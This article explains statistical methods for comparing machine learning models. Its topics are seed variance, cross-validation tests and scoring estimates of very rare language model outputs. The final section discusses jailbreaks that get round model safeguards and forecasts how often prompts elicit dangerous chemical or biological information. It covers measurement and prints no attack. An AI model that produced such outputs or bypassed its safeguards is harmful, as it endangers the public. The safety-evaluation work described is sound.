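A single training run is sometimes enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accepts one run for measurements such as a speed-up averaged over many prompts, where the error comes mainly from variation within the run, but not for a two-point gain in accuracy, because the variation between training runs is larger.

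### Whether tail metrics vary more

Arithmetic suggests that tail recall varies more across seeds than accuracy does. Suppose a map has 1,000 cells, ten of which are hotspots. Four of the hotspots score so close to the alarm threshold that a model trained with a new seed has an even chance of detecting each one, independently of the others. Tail recall then has a standard deviation of √(4 × 0.25)/10, or 0.10, across seeds. The same four cells give accuracy a standard deviation of 0.001, because accuracy is averaged over all 1,000 cells.

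*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports results for 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their seeds. On ordinary test images, the mean accuracy was 75.9% and the standard deviation was 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Both test sets had the same number of images, so sample size cannot explain the larger standard deviation. The paper attributes it to underspecification, meaning that the training data do not determine how a model should behave on unusual inputs, so its behavior on them depends on the seed.

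This is indirect evidence about rare events, because pixelated images are harder inputs, not a rare class. The standard deviation was also much smaller for two other kinds of input, at 0.3 points for images with altered brightness and 0.2 for photographs of objects in unusual settings.

Accuracy on a small group of cases varies across seeds partly because the group is small. The same study trained ten classifiers of skin conditions and found that accuracy within some skin types varied more across seeds than overall accuracy did. To check whether group size alone could explain this, the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels and recalculated the spread. Group size could explain the spread for three of the four skin types reported, but probably not for the fourth (p = 0.03). Anyone who reports a tail metric over several seeds could run the same check.

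The contrast is larger in Yuan and Zobel's results. They trained BERT, a language model, to detect false statements, and over 100 seeds the standard deviation was 0.009 for accuracy and 0.163 for precision. Resampling the test set for one trained model changed precision by only 0.036, so most of the variation came from training. Failed runs probably explain some of it. One RoBERTa model had an accuracy of 0.67, a recall of exactly 0.50 and a precision of 0.34, as expected from a classifier that puts every statement in the larger of two classes. Yuan and Zobel deliberately did not tune the models, and tuning might have prevented some of these failures.

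*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of models that write computer programs, reports that 61.7% of solutions were correct, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points over three seeds. Another 17.3% failed by exceeding time or memory limits, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of either standard deviation.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Preserving rare-item recall under a storage budget*, measured tail recall in systems that recommend books, films, games and other items. They defined the tail as the 80% of items with the fewest interactions in the training data, and tail recall as the share of users' held-out tail items that appeared in the top 20 recommendations. They compared ways of compressing a large model to the same size, using five seeds per method. On film ratings, one compressed model kept 94.6% of the large model's overall ranking score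 but only 25.3% of its tail recall.

Chen and Li computed their confidence intervals by resampling users with the five trained models held fixed, so the intervals leave out variation between seeds. This hardly matters for the largest differences. On book ratings, one small model trained to imitate the large one had a tail recall 4.11 points below that of the best compressed version, with an interval of 3.96 to 4.25. Variation between seeds could matter for the smallest differences, such as a gap of 0.12 points in one comparison on video games, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.23. By a rough calculation, if that gap had a standard deviation of about 0.05 points between seeds, an interval that accounted for it would include zero. Their supplement gives the standard deviation of each method's tail recall, but calculating that interval requires the standard deviation of the difference between methods.

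### Choosing the number of seeds

A pilot study can estimate how many seeds a comparison needs. If V is the variance of the paired difference between runs and δ is the smallest gain worth detecting, the usual formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

This gives an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05 if the true gain is δ. Halving the gain quadruples the number of seeds needed. Reveron-Fonseca applied the formula to two metrics from the same runs: the final success rate, and a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task, which depended on its success rate passing a threshold during training.

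| True gap | Seeds needed for final success rate | Seeds needed for yes-or-no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 3 | 24 |
| 10 points | 11 | 93 |
| 5 points | 43 | 369 |

The smallest figure is too optimistic, because the formula leaves out the larger t-multipliers that small samples need. With a standard deviation of about 12 points, a paired t-interval from three seeds extends roughly 30 points to either side, so it would usually include zero even if the true gap were 20 points.

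The verdict requires more seeds because a small change near its threshold can reverse it, as with the crystals near the stability threshold. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved models with new sampling seeds, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 networks with memory. About 76% of the variance in the verdict came from evaluation rather than training. Evaluating each run three times would therefore reduce the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point gap from 93 to 46. The reduction would be only from 11 to 9 for the final success rate, because most of its variance came from training.

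More seeds also cannot make up for a small test set. Reveron-Fonseca estimates that 21 seeds are enough to measure the gap in success rate to within 5 points on the 64 test maps. A claim about new maps would need 178 seeds for the same precision, and adding test maps would be better.

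## Biomedical and drug-discovery models: paired tests on cross-validation folds

Adding test cases is often impossible in biomedicine, where each one may be a patient's brain scan or a compound that chemists have to make and measure. Researchers with a few hundred or a few thousand cases therefore use cross-validation, which lets every case serve for both training and testing. They divide the data into K equal parts, called folds. For each fold, they train a model on the other folds and test it on that one. To compare two methods, they use the same folds for both and subtract one score from the other in each fold. Many also repeat the procedure with new random folds to get a steadier average.

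The table shows invented results from five repeats of five-fold cross-validation. Each number is a new method's recall minus an old method's, in percentage points.

| Repeat | Difference in each fold | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3, −2.9, 0.6, 1.6, 0.8 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 4.3, −1.9, 2.0, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 3.8, −1.4, 1.8, 1.4, −0.1 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 3.5, 2.3, −1.1, 2.5, −0.6 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 3.0, 2.7, 0.4, 0.1, −0.3 | 1.18 |

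The 25 differences have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2.0. If they were independent, the standard error of the mean would be 2.0/√25, or 0.40. A paired t-test then gives t = 3.0 and p = 0.006, and the signed-rank test gives p = 0.009. Both tests favour the new method, but they assume independent differences, which cross-validation does not produce.

### Why folds depend on each other

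With five folds, any two training sets from the same repeat share three-quarters of their cases. Each test fold also belongs to the training set in the other four rounds. If the dataset happens to contain a few unusual patients who suit the new method, they affect almost every round.

Test folds from different repeats also overlap, sharing a fifth of their cases on average. This is why the means in the table stay between 1.08 and 1.32 while single folds range from −2.9 to 5.3. Every repeat scores the same patients, so agreement between repeats is weak evidence of what would happen with new patients.

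The resulting correlation between folds is usually positive, which distorts a standard test in two ways. The mean varies more from one dataset to another than it would if the folds were independent. The spread across folds also understates how much a single fold's result could vary, because the folds resemble each other.

### How often standard tests go wrong

*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, May 2026) reported how common it is to treat results from cross-validation folds as independent, and how much harm this mistake does. The researchers searched journals with an impact factor of at least 15 for papers published between June 2020 and June 2025, and found 1,875 that compared models. More than half of these gave no clear test or confidence interval for the comparison. In 210 papers, the researchers could identify a test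 on fold results, and 204 (97%) used one that assumes independence, most often the paired t-test or a Wilcoxon test. The share was about as high in journals with strict statistical policies as in the others.

Zeng and colleagues measured false positives using pairs of models with no true difference between them. They drew a sample of 100 to 2,000 cases, made two copies, and shuffled the labels of the same fraction of cases in each copy, choosing the cases independently. They then trained the same algorithm on each copy and scored both models against the correct labels. Neither copy has an advantage on average, so a sound test at the 5% level should report a difference at most 5% of the time.

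The samples came from four datasets covering handwritten digits, brain scans, forest cover and metabolic pathways. The 420 scenarios differed in sample size, noise level and how the models were tuned. The table shows the average false positive rates.

| Test | Data | Ten folds, one run | Ten folds, 30 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test or signed-rank test on folds | All four datasets | about 19% | 77% |
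| Paired t-test on folds | Metabolic pathways | 24% | 81% |
| Paired t-test on individual cases | Metabolic pathways | 38% | 84% |
| Paired t-test on folds | Forest cover | 13% | 72% |
| DeLong test on individual cases | Forest cover | 21% | 77% |

Repeating cross-validation makes the average more stable but the tests much worse. In any one sample, one of the two copies will be slightly better by chance. More repeats measure that chance difference more precisely, and the test treats it as one that would also appear in new samples. As the number of repeats grows, the false positive rate approaches 100%.

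The DeLong test's rate is for AUROC, and the other rates are for accuracy, R-squared and mean squared error. The simulations did not include recall on a rare class, for which the correlation between folds could be higher or lower. Zeng and colleagues also stress that an invalid test does not make a finding false, since a large enough difference would also be significant under a valid test.

### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

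The standard repair dates from 1999 and comes from Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. Suppose there are J fold differences, each with variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their mean D̄ is

Var(D̄) = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/J]

The analyst does not know σ² and has to estimate it from the sample variance S², which is too small on average because correlated values lie closer together:

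E[S²] = σ² × (1 − ρ)

Dividing the first equation by the second gives the variance of the mean in terms of something the analyst can calculate:

Var(D̄) = E[S²] × [1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)]

The ordinary t-test uses only the 1/J term. The second term requires a value for ρ, but the fold differences are not enough to estimate it, because they provide only two statistics (a mean and a variance) for three unknowns (the true mean, σ² and ρ).

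Nadeau and Bengio fill the gap with what they call a naive surrogate. They assume that a model's error on a test case depends on the case and on the size of the training set, but not on which cases the training set contains. Two rounds are then correlated only because they share test cases. If each round draws n₂ test cases at random and trains on the other n₁, two test sets share on average a fraction n₂/(n₁ + n₂) of their cases, and this fraction is the correlation. Substituting it for ρ turns ρ/(1 − ρ) into n₂/n₁, so the corrected statistic is

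t = D̄ / √[(1/J + n₂/n₁) × S²]

In the invented example, each round trains on four folds and tests on one, so n₂/n₁ is 1/4. The factor in front of S² rises from 0.04 to 0.29, and the standard error grows by a factor of √7.25, or about 2.7, from 0.40 to 1.08 points. The t-value falls from 3.0 to 1.1, and the p-value rises from 0.006 to 0.28. The 95% confidence interval, which ran from 0.4 to 2.0 points, now runs from −1.0 to 3.4.

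More repeats would barely reduce the standard error. Even with infinitely many, the factor could not fall below 0.25, which puts the standard error at 1.0. Reducing the standard error substantially would require more patients.

The corrected formula must be applied to the 25 individual fold differences. Zeng and colleagues warn that some researchers first average the folds within each repeat. In the example, applying the formula to the five repeat means gives t = 15, because those means are much more strongly correlated than the formula assumes.

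Even when used properly, the correction depends on its assumed value of the correlation ρ. The true correlation can be higher because models depend on which cases they train on. By a rough calculation, the average false positive rates of 19% and 77% both imply a correlation of about 0.13, while the correction assumes 0.10 for ten folds. The corrected test would then have a false positive rate of about 9%. That fits the main simulations by Zeng and colleagues, in which its rate was significantly above 5% in 44% of scenarios with repeated ten-fold cross-validation and in 19% with five folds. In a second kind of simulation, the corrected test kept its false positive rate to 5%. It was also accurate or slightly conservative in Nadeau and Bengio's own simulations, on recognising letters.

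### Estimating the correlation by splitting the data

Zeng and colleagues propose a test that estimates ρ instead of assuming it, called SHARP (Split-HAlf RePeated):

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Run K-fold cross-validation separately in each half, and average the fold differences to get one number per half.
3. Repeat with new random halves, J times in all.
4. Estimate the variance and the correlation from the J pairs, and divide the overall mean by the resulting standard error.

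The two numbers in each pair are independent because the halves have no cases in common. Half their squared difference therefore has an expected value of σ², with no correlation mixed in. Numbers from different repeats are correlated, and once σ² is known, their spread reveals ρ. The variance of the overall mean is

Var(D̄) = σ² × [1/(2J) + ρ(J − 1)/J]

Nadeau and Bengio had already used independent halves in 1999, for a second test that deliberately overestimates the variance.

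SHARP kept false positives to about 5% or below in nearly all of the 420 scenarios, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference about 96% of the time. Its power to detect real differences was 28 percentage points higher than that of Dietterich's 5×2 test, which runs two-fold cross-validation five times. The 5×2 test has less power because it estimates the difference from only one of its ten results. SHARP's power was similar to or slightly higher than that of the corrected t-test.

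SHARP's drawback is that every model trains on less than half the data. With five folds, each training set contains 40% of the cases instead of 80%, so a method that needs a lot of data may look worse than it would with a larger training set. Rare events make this more serious, because a dataset with 50 events leaves ten in each test fold of ordinary five-fold cross-validation but only five under SHARP. Zeng and colleagues recommend SHARP as the default and the corrected t-test as a reasonable alternative for small samples, so the corrected t-test is the more practical choice for many studies of rare events.

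### Guidelines for drug discovery

Chemists use learned predictors to decide which molecules to make. In *Practically Significant Method Comparison Protocols for Machine Learning*, Ash, Wognum and colleagues (2025) explain how to compare these predictors. Most of them work for pharmaceutical or biotechnology companies. For datasets of 500 to 100,000 molecules, they recommend five repeats of five-fold cross-validation, the same design as in the invented example.

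The recommended test is a repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA), followed by Tukey's honestly significant difference test. The ANOVA models each score as the sum of an overall mean, a method effect, a fold effect and random noise. Accounting for the fold effect removes differences between folds from the comparison, as pairing does. If the ANOVA detects a difference among the methods, Tukey's test identifies which pairs differ.

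Tukey's test also corrects for many comparisons. Ten methods form 45 pairs, and if each pair had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 90%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Tukey's test instead bases its cut-off on the gap expected by chance between the best and worst methods. With three methods and 25 folds, a difference must exceed about 2.42 standard errors under Tukey's test and 2.48 under Bonferroni, compared with 2.01 for a single comparison. Researchers who use several metrics should also divide the ANOVA's significance level by the number of metrics, so that six metrics require p < 0.0083 for each.

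The weak point is the claim that the 25 folds are "sufficiently independent". Ash and colleagues support it with an experiment in which this design reasonably approximated the variance from a more computationally intensive form of cross-validation. But with only two methods, their procedure reduces to the ordinary paired t-test. If the correlation between folds is 0.2, as the Nadeau–Bengio correction assumes for five folds, that test would give a false positive about 45% of the time when the methods are equally good. Zeng and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they measured false positives directly, although not for exactly this design. Readers can approximate the correction by making the published confidence intervals 2.7 times as wide.

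Ash and colleagues ask researchers to explain how a difference between models would change a decision, such as which compounds to make, rather than setting a single threshold for a difference that matters. A team that wants a reliable shortlist might require precision of at least 75% and compare the models' recall at that level. A team that wants to discard bad compounds might fix recall at 90% and compare how many of them each model removes.

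They also recommend comparing each model's performance with a lower limit, the score of a model that always predicts the mean or the majority class, and an upper limit set by experimental noise. Laboratory measurements of a drug's potency typically vary by a factor of two, or 0.3 on a logarithmic scale, so an MAE below 0.3 is suspect.

A solubility example shows how the choice of metric can change the conclusion. The researchers trained three models on 2,173 compounds. Two were versions of ChemProp, a neural network for molecules, one trained on solubility alone (single-task) and the other on several properties at once (multitask). The third was LightGBM, which uses boosted trees. In the last two columns, a compound counts as soluble if its solubility is above 100 micromoles per litre.

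| Difference in mean score | MAE | R-squared | Precision | Recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task minus multitask ChemProp | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.08 (0.06 to 0.10) |
| Single-task ChemProp minus LightGBM | −0.07 | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.17 (0.15 to 0.19) |
| Multitask ChemProp minus LightGBM | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 (0.07 to 0.11) |

R-squared gives no reason to prefer either ChemProp model. But when the models are used as filters, the single-task model finds 8 more of every 100 soluble compounds, with precision about two points lower. Widening the interval for the difference in recall 2.7 times gives roughly 0.03 to 0.13, which still excludes zero. With the same correction, the interval for the difference in precision includes zero.

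When nobody can say what difference would matter, Ash and colleagues accept Cohen's d as a last resort. It divides the difference between two means by a standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The result depends on the choice of standard deviation. Williams divides by the standard deviation of the paired differences, which gives 1.2/2.0 = 0.6 in the invented example, a medium effect. Ash and colleagues use the pooled standard deviation of the two methods' scores. If each method's recall had a standard deviation of 5 points across folds, d would be 0.24, a small effect. Both versions also change with the size of the test folds, so neither can replace a judgement about whether a difference of 1.2 points of recall matters.

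### The dispute over significance testing

Even with a corrected standard error, researchers disagree about whether to test for significance at all, and what unit to test on.

Demšar (2006) recommends comparing methods across datasets instead of across folds. For two methods, the analyst takes one average difference per dataset and applies the signed-rank test. For more than two, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks the k methods on each of N datasets and compares their mean ranks Rⱼ:

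χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [Σ Rⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4]

If all methods were equally good, their mean ranks would be about the same and χ² would be small. If χ² is large, a follow-up test shows which methods differ.

Comparing methods across separate datasets avoids the problem of overlapping folds, because the datasets share no cases. Ranks also remain meaningful when a gain of one point means different things on different datasets. This approach supports the broader claim that a method is better across many tasks. The main obstacle is finding enough datasets. The signed-rank test needs at least six to reach p < 0.05, and Zeng and colleagues note that biomedical researchers often struggle to find two or three. With two to five, they suggest running a valid test on each and checking whether the results agree.

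Ranks also discard the size of each win. Williams describes a comparison of a graph neural network with a large language model on recognising natural mixed-language sentences in 11 language pairs. The graph network did better on four pairs, so its mean rank was 1.64 and the language model's was 1.36, for which the Friedman test gives χ² = 0.82 and p = 0.37. On Danish and English, only the graph network was right in 198 cases and only the language model in 159. On German and English, the counts were 66 and 63. The Friedman test counts these as equal wins for the graph network.

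Benavoli and colleagues (2017) and Williams prefer a Bayesian estimate, which gives a probability distribution over the size of the true difference. The analyst chooses a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter, such as one percentage point either way. If at least 95% of the probability lies inside the region, the methods are practically equivalent. If at least 95% lies beyond it on one side, one method is practically better. Otherwise, the analyst reports that the comparison is inconclusive.

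The best argument for this approach is that researchers want to know whether two methods differ enough to matter in practice, and it estimates the probability that they do. A significance test cannot show that two methods are equivalent, and with enough data even a trivial difference will be statistically significant. On the Danish and English sentences, McNemar's test gave p = 0.045 in favour of the graph network. The Bayesian version was inconclusive, with a 57% probability of a practical advantage and a 43% probability of practical equivalence.

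Williams also argues, following Gelman and colleagues, that making many comparisons is less of a problem for Bayesians, because two methods are almost never exactly equal, so falsely rejecting equality is not the main worry. This argument is less reassuring when someone compares 45 pairs and reports the most impressive one. Estimating all the methods jointly in one model could allow for that selection, but Williams leaves this to future work.

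The case for keeping significance tests is that their error rates can be checked. A 5% test has a stated error rate, so Zeng and colleagues could show that the standard tests fail to meet it. A region of practical equivalence also requires a judgement on which honest researchers may differ. When no natural choice exists, Williams's default region extends a tenth of the standard deviation of the differences on either side of zero. If this default were applied to folds, the width of the region would depend on fold size.

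Berrar (2024), in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, mainly criticizes how people interpret p-values. In an older survey he cites, 60% of 70 academic psychologists thought that p = 0.01 meant a 99% chance of getting a significant result again. Berrar puts the chance at about 75%, assuming the true effect is as large as the observed one. Under the same assumption, a result exactly at the threshold of p = 0.05 has only a 50% chance of being significant again, because a repeat of the study on new data is equally likely to land above or below the threshold.

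Berrar proposes lowering the p-value threshold to about 0.003 for a replication probability of around 95%. That probability depends on how one estimates the spread of the test statistic. If the statistic is normal with a standard deviation of 1, p = 0.003 gives only about 84%. The estimates are also very uncertain. For a method that wins on 29 of 44 datasets (p = 0.049), Berrar estimates a replication probability of 57%, with a range from 2.5% to 99%, which he calls too wide to be practically useful. His argument is more convincing as a warning against trusting p-values just below 0.05 than as a case for reporting a new number.

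The next table shows the results of applying each approach to the 25 differences in the invented example. The Bayesian row uses the same corrected standard error as the corrected t-test and a region of one point either way.

| Approach | Result for the mean gain of 1.2 points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paired t-test | p = 0.006, significant |
| Signed-rank test on folds | p = 0.009, significant |
| Corrected t-test | p = 0.28, interval −1.0 to 3.4 |
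| Rank test across datasets | One dataset, one win, no conclusion possible |
| Bayesian estimate | 57% practically better, 40% equivalent, 3% practically worse, so undecided |
| Replication probability | About 17% chance that a repeat on new data is significant in the same direction |

According to each of the last four rows, this dataset does not establish an improvement. The rows differ mainly in how much information they provide. The Bayesian row is probably the most useful for choosing a method now, because it shows that the new method is unlikely to be much worse.

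A Bayesian analysis still needs to correct for dependence between folds. With Williams's default region, which is 0.2 points either way here, and the uncorrected standard error of 0.40, the probability that the new method is practically better is 99%. With the corrected standard error, it is 82%, which leaves the question open.

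## Rare outputs of language models: scoring estimates of very small probabilities

The test data in the earlier cases contained at least a few events, but a company about to release a language model may have none. Its safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of prompts, while users send a popular model billions a day. An output too rare to appear in testing, such as usable instructions for making a dangerous chemical, can still appear many times in use, and a single one may be enough to cause serious harm. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, that fails thousands of times in an evaluation but works after a million attempts in real use. Developers therefore want to estimate the probability of such outputs before release.

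### What a clean test rules out

If each use has probability p of producing the unwanted output, n independent trials all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 10,000 trials without an event give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.0003 on the event's probability, which still allows up to about 30,000 events in 100 million uses. Lowering the bound to one event in 100 million uses would take 300 million trials without an event.

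A test with no events also doesn't show how far the true probability lies below the bound. The measured rate is zero whether the true probability is 1 in a million or 1 in a trillion. Measuring the rate takes even more trials than bounding it, because a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 events. That means about 10 million trials for a probability of 1 in 100,000, and 100 billion for 1 in a billion.

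### What the studies estimate

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, address the general problem of estimating how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property when the input is drawn at random from a precisely defined distribution. They consider properties so rare that random sampling would almost never find an example.

Wu and Hilton deliberately chose a simple test case. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers that always output their highest-scoring token (a word or word fragment). The rare event is the model outputting a particular target token. For each of eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or random English words, they chose 256 targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these reference probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs, but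 allowed each estimation method only 65,536.

They compared two families of methods:

- Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. If the altered distribution makes an input 100,000 times as likely, a hit on that input counts as 1/100,000 of a hit.
- Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the target. It does not need to find an input that triggers the event.

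A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used each prompt's elicitation probability, the share of its answers that show the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that appears safe in one trial may have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. From these probabilities, Jones and colleagues forecast three risks: the highest elicitation probability among n prompts, the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour when each is answered once.

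The forecast converts each elicitation probability into a score, −ln(−ln(probability)), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Suppose the top prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top prompt in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds. The top prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the top prompt in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

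Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The method's forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The method's forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Jones and colleagues also report how often each method underestimated the probability, because underestimates give developers a false sense of security. Their method did so in 34% of forecasts and the simpler one in 72%.

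Two papers estimate other quantities. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often random sampling from the model produces a rare output. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of a safety violation per turn of conversation in a population where a stated share of users are attackers. A model can be very safe on one fixed prompt and still fail often across a population that includes attackers, so the two probabilities are not interchangeable.

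### One estimate too high and one too low

Let r be the estimate divided by the true probability, so that r is 10 for an estimate ten times too high and 0.1 for one ten times too low. Four ways of scoring the error are:

- Squared relative error: (r − 1)²
- Squared log error: (log₁₀ r)²
- Absolute log error: |log₁₀ r|, which Yang and colleagues summarise by its 95th percentile over repeated runs
- Itakura–Saito loss: 1/r + ln r − 1, which Wu and Hilton used

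| | Ten times too high | Ten times too low | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared relative error | 81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Squared log error | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Absolute log error | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 1.40 | 6.70 | infinite |

The squared relative error of an underestimate can't exceed 1, however far below the true value it is, so an estimate of zero scores the same as one that is twice the true value. The average squared relative error of plain sampling is about 1/(np), where n is the number of samples and p the true probability. For an event with a probability of one in 10 billion, a method that always answered zero would therefore have an error a million times smaller than plain sampling with 10,000 samples. Yang and colleagues found a real case with a token about that rare. Their estimates for it were widely scattered and mostly too low, but its squared relative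 error improved more over plain sampling than that of any other token.

Each log error is the same for both estimates in the table. The 95th percentile is lenient in a different way, because it ignores the worst 5% of runs. A method that returned zero in 4% of runs and the exact answer in the rest would get a perfect score. Yang and colleagues chose the percentile because a few enormous overestimates can dominate an average of squared relative errors, and an evaluation with a few hundred runs may contain none of them.

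For an event with a probability of 1.25 in a million, Yang and colleagues calculate that plain sampling needs about 2.4 million samples for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. This is 3/p, which by the rule of three is the number of samples that gives a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. With fewer samples, more than 5% of the estimates would be zero.

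Itakura–Saito loss penalises the low estimate nearly five times as heavily as the high one. Unlike the other three metrics, it is a proper score. Suppose the evidence makes true probabilities of 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 equally likely. The expected number of events in 100 million uses is then 5,050. The table below shows the single estimate with the best expected score under each metric, and the number of events it implies.

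| Metric | Best estimate | Events in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Squared relative error | about 1 in 990,000 | 101 |
| Squared log error, or 95th percentile of absolute log error | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Itakura–Saito loss | about 1 in 19,800 | 5,050 |

An estimator tuned on either of the first two rows may therefore understate the expected harm, even though its log errors look balanced.

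### How the loss changes the ranking

Itakura–Saito loss has a practical problem, which is that rare-event methods often return zero. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them, and they used the true probabilities to fit it. A developer estimating an unknown risk could not do that. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a loss that stays finite at zero and needs no such adjustment. Leaving out the small constant that keeps it finite, it is

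loss = ∫ (u − 1) u^(−α) du, from u = 1 to u = r

The evaluator chooses α. At α = 1.5, the loss is the same for an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low. At 2, it equals Itakura–Saito loss, and higher values penalise underestimates more. For audits of catastrophic risk, Parulekar and Liu suggest an α between 3 and 6. At 4, an estimate ten times too low is penalised 1,750 times as heavily as one ten times too high. A second setting, γ, gives rarer targets more weight in the average, so a target ten times rarer counts 10^γ times as much.

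Parulekar and Liu compared four estimators on Wu and Hilton's models and targets. MHIS and ITGIS are Wu and Hilton's two importance-sampling methods. QLD, Wu and Hilton's main activation method, splits the internal values from each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. GA-AMLS, Parulekar and Liu's own method, also works on internal values, but it reaches the rare event through a series of intermediate thresholds. About 40% of its samples pass each threshold, so it takes about 23 steps to reach a probability of one in a billion. The table shows the average loss over the eight input distributions, with γ at 0.

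| α | Layers | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 2 | 1 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 2 | 4 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS has the lowest loss when overestimates and underestimates count equally, though only narrowly on the two-layer model, and QLD has the lowest when underestimates count more. Both halves of the table use the same estimates. QLD's estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest targets, and a loss that mainly penalises underestimates barely penalises this. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average but has a few very low estimates. On the two-layer model with α at 1.5, two-thirds of GA-AMLS's total loss comes from one input distribution, the random hexadecimal characters. The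 two importance-sampling methods do badly throughout because they often return zero for the rarest targets.

Giving more weight to the tail has a smaller effect. QLD overestimates the rarest targets most, so with α at 2, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrows QLD's lead but does not reverse it. With α at 1.5, raising γ strengthens the case for GA-AMLS.

Wu and Hilton had instead ranked both importance-sampling methods ahead of QLD. Parulekar and Liu dropped the adjustment that had replaced zeros with sensible values, and corrected an error in the published QLD code that had worsened its results. Both changes favour QLD, so the new ranking does not show that the original loss alone caused the earlier one.

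A developer should choose α before seeing the results, as with K in the overdose rankings, and base the choice on what the estimate is for. An auditor who would rather investigate ten false alarms than miss one real danger has good reason to prefer QLD, which also takes roughly 300 to 400 times less computing time per target. But a high score earned by overestimating is not evidence of accuracy, and it is of little use to a developer who needs to know whether a safety measure halved the risk.

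### Noise in the reference values

Scoring an estimate requires a true probability to compare it with, but for rare events the reference value used for this is itself an estimate. If the reference is based on K observed events, K has a standard deviation of about √K from chance alone, so the reference has a relative standard error of about 1/√K.

| Events observed | Relative standard error |
|---|---|
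| 4.3 | 48% |
| 20 | 22% |
| 50 | 14% |
| 100 | 10% |

The first row is the expected number of events in Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion runs when the true probability is one in a billion. Even a perfect estimator would appear wrong on such targets. Tail weighting makes this worse. With γ at 1, a target at one in a billion counts 10,000 times as much as a target at one in 100,000, so the average depends mostly on the least reliable references.

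Parulekar and Liu checked how much this matters by dropping targets with fewer than 20 events, and then those with fewer than 50. GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model when α was 1.5 and the tail had no extra weight, but it stayed ahead when γ was 1 or 2. Its advantage is therefore concentrated among rare targets but does not come only from the noisiest ones. For targets with at least 2,000 events, QLD had the lower loss on the two-layer and four-layer models. The noise is also too small to explain the main differences between methods. It is at most about 0.2 orders of magnitude, while each method's errors vary by 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude from one target to another.

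Noise in the references limits the conclusions more in the study by Wang and colleagues. Their estimates of jailbreak probability differ from the references by 2.6% on average, but the references' confidence intervals extend 27.9% to either side on average. This close agreement therefore does not establish that the estimates are within 2.6% of the true probabilities.

Yang and colleagues avoided most of the noise by choosing events whose probability they could estimate even from runs where the event didn't happen. Their main event is a given token appearing anywhere in the output. Summing the model's probability for that token at each step until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate from every run. For their rarest events, this reduced the relative standard error to about 1%.

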